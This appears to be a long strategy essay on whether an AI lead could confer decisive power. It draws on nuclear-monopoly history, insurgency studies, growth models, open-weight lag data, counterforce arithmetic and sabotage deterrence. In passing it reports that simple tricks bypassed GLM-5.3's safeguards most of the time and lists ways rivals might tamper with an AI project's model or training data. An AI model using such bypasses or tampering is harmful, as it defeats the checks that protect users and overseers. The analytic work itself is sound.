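The arsenal was tiny for most of that time. The government released the official figures in 1993 and 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Past's *The ultimate arms race* gives the same figures for 1946, 1947, 1948 and 1950.

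| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Even these figures overstate the arsenal. In the spring of 1947 there were parts for perhaps seven bombs, none of them assembled. Military planners thought they needed about 400. One witness recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the state of the stockpile, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Few other people knew the number. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, asked in a 1949 speech whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, as the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reports. The Soviet government may have known more about the stockpile than most senators did, because the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on uranium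 and plutonium production figures.

American officials first hoped the atomic bomb would make Soviet leaders easier to deal with. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London to settle the future of Eastern Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the weapon and conceded nothing on Romania or Bulgaria, and the conference ended without agreement.

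In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused and wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan would have required it to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them.

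According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the Truman administration decided that only an effective atomic arsenal could persuade Soviet leaders to leave struggling nations alone. Communists still took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Stalin closed the roads and railways to West Berlin. Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but these could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept West Berlin supplied until after Stalin gave up the blockade in May 1949.

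The American nuclear monopoly may have made Stalin more cautious. He did not shoot down the transport aircraft in the Berlin airlift or invade Western Europe. But he had just fought a ruinous war and had reason to fear American industry even without the bomb, so nobody can say how much of his caution was due to the monopoly.

Several officers and public figures wanted to use the US nuclear monopoly while it lasted, by war or by ultimatum. One reason not to was the shortage of bombs. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States therefore had no decisive strategic advantage,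 because the Soviet Union could still seriously harm people the Americans wanted to protect.

American leaders also thought they had more time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, said the Soviets might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the Soviets tested one the following month. Asterisk notes that such guesses drove policy throughout the American nuclear monopoly.

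Neither reason explains why Truman rejected preventive war in 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five, with no good way of delivering them to America. When his navy secretary publicly called for a war to compel peace, the White House disowned the speech, and the air force suspended a general who had offered to destroy the Soviet bomb sites. Officials argued that a surprise attack would be repugnant to Americans and would leave the United States with a devastated country to occupy. This is evidence that a leading state can hold back for reasons other than weakness, but it comes from only one government, which still expected heavy losses in Europe if it attacked.

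### Vietnam and two explanations for defeat

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) measures a country's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. On that measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965, even with their total halved to allow for commitments elsewhere.

American firepower won most of the pitched battles in Vietnam. North Vietnam's commanders responded by fighting so close to American units that the Americans could not call in aircraft or artillery without hitting their own troops, and by putting more effort into the guerrilla war. American bombing and shelling in the South killed many civilians, which helped the guerrillas. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported that the targets bombers had destroyed in the North had no military value. The Soviet Union and China kept North Vietnam supplied,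 and fear of a war with China discouraged Washington from invading the North.

Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributed such defeats to a difference in resolve. The weaker side is fighting to survive, so it will accept almost any losses. The stronger side's survival is not at stake, so it has to balance the war against its other political and economic aims. If victory does not come quickly, voters or rival politicians force their government to withdraw. The weaker side can therefore win without defeating the enemy's army, as long as the weaker side survives until then.

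Arreguín-Toft objected that strong states often persuade themselves that their survival is at stake. Britain, for example, fought the Boers because it believed the safety of India, and so of the whole empire, depended on the sea route past the Cape. He added that Mack could not explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weak sides have become more successful. Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title counts the wars since 1800 in which the stronger side was at least five times as powerful by his measure, again after halving the stronger side's power.

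| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

His own explanation is strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do. He also counts a strong state's mistreatment or bombing of civilians as an indirect strategy, and calls it barbarism. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the strong won 76 per cent of the wars. When they used different kinds, the weak won 63 per cent, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. The delay produces the political pressure that Mack described. Mao's victory in China taught other movements to fight as guerrillas, while the great powers were preparing for tank battles in Europe.

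Strategy seems to explain who won better than it explains the trend. Wars of mismatched strategies rose only from 5.9 per cent of the total in the first period to 22.2 per cent in the last. If the odds in each kind of war had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the weak side's share of victories from about 26 to 33 per cent, but the share actually rose from 12 to 51 per cent. His definitions also account for part of the result. He counts stalemates as defeats for the strong, and he classes a bombing campaign as barbarism only if it continued after damage reports had cast doubt on its value, which tends to exclude campaigns that worked.

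The theory also implies that brutality works against guerrillas if the strong side is willing to go far enough. Russia subdued the Chechens by 1859 partly by cutting down the forests that sheltered them. Britain beat the Boers with the help of concentration camps, in which as many as 28,000 women and children died.

### How machines made armies worse at small wars

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, examined 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won nearly 81 per cent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. The success rate of other states fell just as steeply, from 80 to 33 per cent.

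"Rage Against the Machines" (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) attributes the decline in states' victories over insurgents to the replacement of soldiers by vehicles. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the people around them, often by force, so they learned the local languages and quarrels and had a good idea of who was helping the rebels. A mechanised army brings its supplies from home and has little contact with the population. It cannot tell insurgents from bystanders, so it punishes the wrong people and creates more insurgents.

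Lyall and Wilson estimated that, in wars against rebels after 1917, governments with the most mechanised armies (one vehicle for every 11 to 108 soldiers) were 50 per cent less likely to win than those with the least mechanised (more than 834 soldiers per vehicle), other factors being equal. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 7 to 89 per cent. Substantial foreign support for the rebels lowered a government's estimated chance of victory by 87 per cent, and being a foreign occupier lowered it by 59 per cent. National power improved governments' chances before 1917 but made no clear difference afterwards.

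### Gaps too large for the samples

Arreguín-Toft's measure of power leaves out technology. Taken literally, it would make China more than 30 times as strong as Britain in 1839, even after halving China's score and not counting British India. China had some 400 million people and, on paper, 800,000 troops. His percentages show what happened when one side had far more people and soldiers than the other, so they are a poor guide to how a state with far better machines and little need for soldiers would fare.

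The conditions that helped weak sides to win might also be missing. Many had foreign patrons, but they would have none if the AI leader had no serious rival. Mechanised armies failed because they did not know whom they were fighting, and AI surveillance could identify their enemies. The great powers also limited their aims and the force they used. In Vietnam, the United States wanted a friendly government in Saigon and never used nuclear weapons.

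The samples also exclude the most one-sided conflicts. Arreguín-Toft counts only wars with an average of at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Lyall and Wilson require 1,000 in total, with at least 100 casualties on each side, which leaves out any group too weak to inflict that many. They admit they have surely missed nineteenth-century groups whose enemies destroyed them completely.

Tasmania probably falls below both thresholds. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when the British arrived in 1803. They killed more than 200 colonists in the 1820s and early 1830s, but by the mid-1830s violence and disease had left only about 200 Aboriginal Tasmanians in British custody on a smaller island. The colonists wanted the land and had little use for Aboriginal labour, so the Tasmanians had almost nothing to withhold. The harm they could do made the colonial government more determined to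 remove them.

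## Does a lead in AI last?

Japan took 52 years to catch up with Western navies, and the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight AI models between two and eight months behind the best closed ones. The value of such a short lead depends on how much the leader can do in those months and on whether followers continue to catch up as quickly.

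### When growth speeds up

Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. If economic output, or the amount of research that AI systems do, doubles every 12 months, the leader is half a doubling ahead and always has about 1.4 times as much as the rival.

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, four doublings could take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After those 22.5 months, the leader has grown 16-fold. The rival, six months behind, has had 16.5 months of growth, enough for the first doubling and three quarters of the second, so it has grown about 3.4-fold.

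| Months since the leader started | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |

The rival is six months behind in every row. If the leader stopped growing at 16, the rival would catch up six months later. Acceleration therefore widens the gap in capability while the delay stays at six months. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to lengthen the delay or use its temporary advantage to do something the rival could not undo.

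Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more AI and robots, which produce more output, so its growth rate keeps rising. In Davidson's simplest model, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The largest country's share of world output then grows until it exceeds 99 per cent. Davidson treats his conclusions as tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

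Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks a leader in AI might get that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent of world output. The American share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, so his estimate makes sense only if the eightfold rise is in the ratio of American to foreign output. Together, the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

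No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Davidson argues that a leader could still survive a break in trade. If every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and it would soon recover if its economy doubled at least once a year. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that kept it growing fastest.

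This reply assumes that the break would hurt everyone equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and depends more on foreign suppliers than they do on it. If its output fell to a sixth of its previous level and everyone else's to a third, its share would drop to 43 per cent, and the others could outgrow it.

### What the leader would have to prevent

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to his argument to be that followers can copy the leader. Imitating technologies that the leader had to discover helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks that the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train other models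 on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

Commerce would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping German manufacturers, for example, to build robots. Those robots and the next generation they built would be in Germany. The manufacturers might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed for the work, but an AI company with a monopoly could keep most of it.

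No one holds such a monopoly yet. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities, with Google close behind.

A government that wanted to outgrow everyone else would therefore have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales and accept lower income for a time. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this to other democracies. He finds it more plausible that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or that a small group would seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the economy.

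Members of such a bloc would also have to trust one another. If countries with 51 per cent of world output could leave the other 49 per cent behind, a group with just over half of the bloc's output could later do the same to its partners. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might prevent this, and that a single country would not have the problem because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

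Even a leader that succeeded would eventually reach the limits of technology, and others would then catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed the rest in proportion to their economies, a country with 90 per cent of world output would keep 90 per cent of that energy even after everyone else had equally good technology. The leader would first have to launch the equipment in view of its rivals, and Davidson leaves aside whether they would use force to stop it.

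Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world too, although he would bet against it. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI and control of most of the world's productive equipment, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson's own estimate was that equipment would take about a year to double just after AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought.

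### A model of widening gaps

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, asks when copying is fast enough to close a gap. The model has a leading bloc and a following bloc. It tracks the gap in the quality of their AI, the gap in how widely they use it, and the gap in the hardware they run it on. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, and once the initial head start has faded two equations are enough:

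- yearly change in the quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × usage gap
- yearly change in the usage gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × usage gap

Rivals' copying makes *a* negative, but *a* can be positive if better AI speeds up its own improvement. The number *b* measures how much developers learn from their AI's use, and *c* measures how much improving AI increases its use. The follower's adoption of AI makes *d* negative. Both gaps close only if *a* + *d* is negative and *a* × *d* is larger than *b* × *c*.

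If *a* and *d* are both −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. But if *b* and *c* are both 0.3, the gaps widen, because the product of *b* and *c* (0.09) is larger than the product of *a* and *d* (0.04). A lead can therefore grow even when rivals copy steadily and AI does not improve itself. If hardware is scarce, the leader can also spend its extra income on chips and learn from running more AI on them. Slow investment delays the widening but does not by itself prevent it.

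Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition thousands of times with randomly chosen numbers. Depending on the initial head start and the speed of investment, the gap tended to close in 20 to 24 per cent of runs. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months made this outcome more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. In the remaining runs the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer than the follower.

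These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely, so five eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing AI from the start. In the two-equation version above, every such run diverges. About 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps came from these runs. The top of the range also depends on an assumption that a quarter of the leader's speed-up survives copying, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about that assumption.

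The model leaves out alliances and political reactions, and in it copying does not get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, some gaps that widen without limit in the model would instead level off at a very large size.

The simulations are more useful for comparing kinds of lead. Sytsma tested measures, such as tight controls on the leader's chips and supply chains, that the follower imposed once the leader was five times as rich. At medium strength, these measures prevented a 100-fold gap in about 6 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcing AI and about two thirds of the runs without it. The second figure comes from only about 80 runs, but the difference is large. A lead built on investment leaves others more time and more ways to interfere than one built on AI that improves itself.

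### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence on catching up, because anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before an open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. These lags show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. The later Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026.

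Government testers found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag in hacking of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a later model from China's Zhipu AI.

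After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Kimi K3 beat the leading American models on some benchmarks, including one for designing web pages, but Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall.

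The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability together that month. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. In another, they had to break through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
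|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker. The network had no defenders, and the institutes called the assessment preliminary. The results still contradict the claim that the gap is a matter of weeks, at least for hacking. Kimi K3 did improve on GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, which reached only step 11 on average.

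### Copying, chips and secrecy

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on difficult attacks. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model can learn only from what the stronger one produces, and American companies try to stop their public models from writing attacks. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from distillation.

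Distillation lets a follower stay close cheaply, but only while the leader sells access to its models. American companies are making distillation harder. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and developers now hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Washington has also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks chips. Tom's Hardware thinks these obstacles could increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

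Raschka's figures do not show this yet, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than any other model he mentions. Moonshot may have trained it before the new obstacles had much effect, so the next Chinese models will be a better test.

The leader can also withhold its best models from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In the paper's simulated tests, simple tricks got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

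Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but an independent test points to the same conclusion. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the flaws from repairs that had not yet reached users. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did not stop the ability from spreading, but it gave defenders several months to repair software first.

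### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind in early December. On another Artificial Analysis index, it scored 47 in late November, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the second index so that developers could not train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. But even when the tests are fair, a model that is only a few months behind can be much weaker.

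One reason is the pace of progress. A study by the firm Lyptus Research measured hacking tasks by how long an expert would need to do them, and found that the length of task AI could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, so they could handle tasks about half as long as the leading models could. If the doubling time fell to two months and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks only about a seventh as long. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that the lag was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", meaning that more progress happens in each month.

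Small differences in reliability also add up over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 72 per cent of its attacks, while one that does so 95 per cent of the time completes 19 per cent. Real models can often go back and correct a mistake, which reduces the difference, but a follower that is nearly as good at each step may still fail at most of the tasks that matter.

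A lag in model quality also doesn't measure how many copies of a model each country can run. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so with equally good models it could run roughly seven times as many copies. This advantage would matter most in work that can be divided among many copies, such as searching for software flaws or running experiments in AI research.

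All these lags compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the leader kept its best systems for its own research, the published lag could shrink while the real lag grew.

A gap on difficult tests can also exaggerate how much most users would lose by using a weaker model. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research, PYMNTS reports. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. A company that needs only those jobs loses little by using the cheaper model, even if that model is bad at breaking into browsers.

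### Measuring the frontier premium

The frontier premium is the gap in usefulness between the best models and the open-weight or cheap alternatives. In the bargaining rule, it is what a buyer loses by falling back on its outside option, so it limits how much a supplier can demand by threatening to cut the buyer off. Neither a lag in months nor a score on one benchmark measures it. As Cloutier and colleagues point out, a benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short time, because early models can barely attempt it and later ones nearly all do well.

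Prices don't measure the premium well either. According to Artificial Analysis figures cited by Flanders-China, an average task cost $0.95 with Kimi K3, $1.06 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Customers who pay more presumably expect better work, but prices also reflect running costs and competition. The premium can even be negative for easy work. AISI found that on hacking tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, so a buyer with only such tasks would be worse off with Claude, the more advanced model.

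A better test would give similar teams the same real job and the same budget, with some using the best closed model and others the best open-weight one. The premium would be the difference in the value of the work they finish. A second round could give each team the share of computing power that its country has. Researchers would need to repeat the test for every important kind of work, because the premium might fall in accounting while it rose in hacking.

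Whether a lead lasts would depend on AI research, and the test would have to include the leader's unreleased models. If the leader's advantage in AI research grows by itself, and grows faster the larger it gets, then Sytsma's *a* is positive and the followers Davidson describes may not be able to copy fast enough. Repeating METR's study of Anthropic at other American developers and at Moonshot, Zhipu or DeepSeek would show whether followers had sped up as well.

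No measurement can determine how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States had to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

If every developer has sped up equally, the future will look like the worked example, in which the rival stays six months behind while the leader's advantage keeps growing. The rival would still reach each level eventually, unless the leader used those six months to stop it.

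## Nuclear deterrence, sabotage and preventive war

A leader that wanted to use a six-month advantage in AI to stop its rivals would have to consider what they could do in the meantime. A state that is falling behind can deter the leader by threatening it with great harm, and nuclear weapons are the strongest means of doing this. It can also try to stop the leader's rise by sabotaging its AI projects or going to war before the gap grows too wide.

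Nine states have nuclear weapons. Their most important protection against a stronger enemy is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. When two enemies both have it, neither can attack without risking its own destruction, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over a state with second-strike capability, an AI leader would first have to remove that state's ability to retaliate.

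### What a disarming strike needs

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. The hardest weapons to target are those that move, such as missiles on trucks and on submarines that stay under water for months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might make it possible to find submerged submarines and pinpoint every mobile launcher. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that some analysts think networks of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft could track missile submarines.

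An attacker who finds a truck-mounted launcher would still have to track it until the moment of impact and correct the missile's course in flight. A missile from another continent takes half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move 20 kilometres.

The attacker would also want to cut the enemy's leaders off from their forces, so that surviving weapons never received an order. But Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can isolate its nuclear command system from outside networks. He also considers stranger methods, such as tiny drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, but thinks the drones would probably miss enough launchers to leave dozens of warheads usable.

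Missile defences would then have to stop whatever the enemy still fired. The whole operation would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse it in full against the real target without starting the war.

### Three survivors on average

Suppose a state has 300 warheads, about as many as France had in the early 2020s, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, about 3 warheads survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 5 per cent (0.99^300). Even if missile defences then stopped nine out of ten survivors, the chance that at least one got through would be about one in four. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 300 without relying on missile defences, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 per cent per warhead.

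The result depends heavily on the assumption that each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Warheads on the same submarine sink together, and all of a state's weapons may depend on the same command system for orders. In the table, the average stays at three survivors, and only what the warheads have in common changes.

| What the warheads share | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Survivors if the attack is not perfect |
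|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5% | usually 1 to 6 |
| Four submarines carrying 75 each | 3 | 96% | usually 75 |
| One command system | 3 | 99% | 300 |

In the last row the attacker tries only to disable the command system, with a 99 per cent chance of preventing the launch of all 300 warheads. If the attack fails, the entire force could still be ready to fire. States therefore prepare for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements make it harder to disable a force by attacking its command system, but they can increase the danger of a launch by mistake.

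An error in the attacker's planning would also affect every warhead at once. Suppose the attacker's simulations give a 99 per cent chance of complete success, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they rest on a false assumption and the strike would fail. The real chance of success is then about 89 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worthwhile. If the strike has probability π of success, costs *I* to mount and brings retaliatory damage *D* if it fails, victory must be worth at least (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. When the cost of mounting the strike is negligible, an attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success needs victory to be worth 19 times the damage from retaliation. With an 89 per cent chance, victory need be worth only about an eighth of that damage, but that is still a lot if retaliation would destroy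 several cities. As *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes, even a low probability that one weapon would survive and strike back could be enough to deter an attack.

### Would AI make such a strike possible?

In 2006, long before today's AI, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending and that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. They renewed the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Their main reason is that weapons have become more accurate and targets easier to see. An accurate warhead can destroy a buried silo that would have survived a near miss, and better sensors make mobile launchers harder to hide.

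But a threatened state can respond, for example by building more warheads. China had perhaps 200 in 2006 and at least 600 by 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Deterrence could therefore survive even if Lieber and Press are right about the trend in weapons.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article whether AI would end mutual assured destruction. They accept that a state that could end it would have unrivalled power to threaten and dominate others. But they think AI probably won't make this possible, according to their interview with 80000_Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026).

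*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a forthcoming paper by Coates that also concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to bring a decisive strategic advantage. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Weisiger argues more simply that nuclear weapons are currently easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single hit could cause intolerable losses.

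Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could change this. The strongest argument for his view is that nuclear forces take a long time to replace. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly accelerates science, a defender that modifies its forces this slowly may be unable to keep up with new ways of defeating them. If weapons research went ten times faster, an attacker would make 110 years of progress at the old pace during the 11 years the defender spent building one submarine.

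The attacker would face delays too, because it would have to manufacture sensors and place them across oceans. The defender could build decoy launchers, change its patrols and put more weapons on alert, all of which take less time than building a new submarine. An attack that needed only software would be more dangerous, because the defender might get no warning. For now the sceptics have the better case. Nobody has publicly shown that AI can reliably perform even one of the necessary tasks against a prepared nuclear power, and a disarming strike needs nearly all of them.

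### Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A leading state could also subdue its rivals while leaving their nuclear forces intact, perhaps with cyberweapons that wreck infrastructure or with much better drones. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "subnuclear dominance" and distinguish it from a complete monopoly on power.

Nuclear threats are a poor defence against pressure applied in small steps. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) explains that using nuclear weapons against an opponent with a second-strike capability may be irrational, because it would probably bring devastating retaliation. France could credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but not because a foreign AI company had taken over its software industry or someone had shut down a regional power grid for a day. The leader in AI could patiently keep each step too small to justify retaliation and still end up with most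 of what it wanted. Nuclear weapons therefore give a state that has fallen behind a good chance of surviving, but much less influence over the conditions it has to accept.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will act before a rival reaches that position. Under their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project. The project threatens rivals' survival if it succeeds and its makers keep control, and everyone's survival if they lose control. Rivals have reason to disable it in either case, so a government that understands this won't attempt it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

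"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly severe attacks that a state could make on a rival's AI project. Spies would first learn what the project is doing. Insiders could then tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers could quietly spoil the training. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical strikes on the data centre, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The closest precedent for the covert steps is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

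*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but rejects that case. Two states each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The threat of sabotage removes the temptation to race alone if it lowers a lone racer's expected payoff from 4 to less than 3.

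The threat can have this effect only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time, can do it lasting damage, and are willing to risk the response.

### Detecting a dangerous project

Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would take only an undiscovered flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program. Delaney agrees that China can probably follow technical work inside American companies. But a spy who knows what a company is building may not know what the system will be able to do. Influential people in China are more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might misjudge the evidence. An unexpected breakthrough could also leave them too little time to respond. Even METR, which had Anthropic's permission, could give only a wide range for how much AI had accelerated the company's work.

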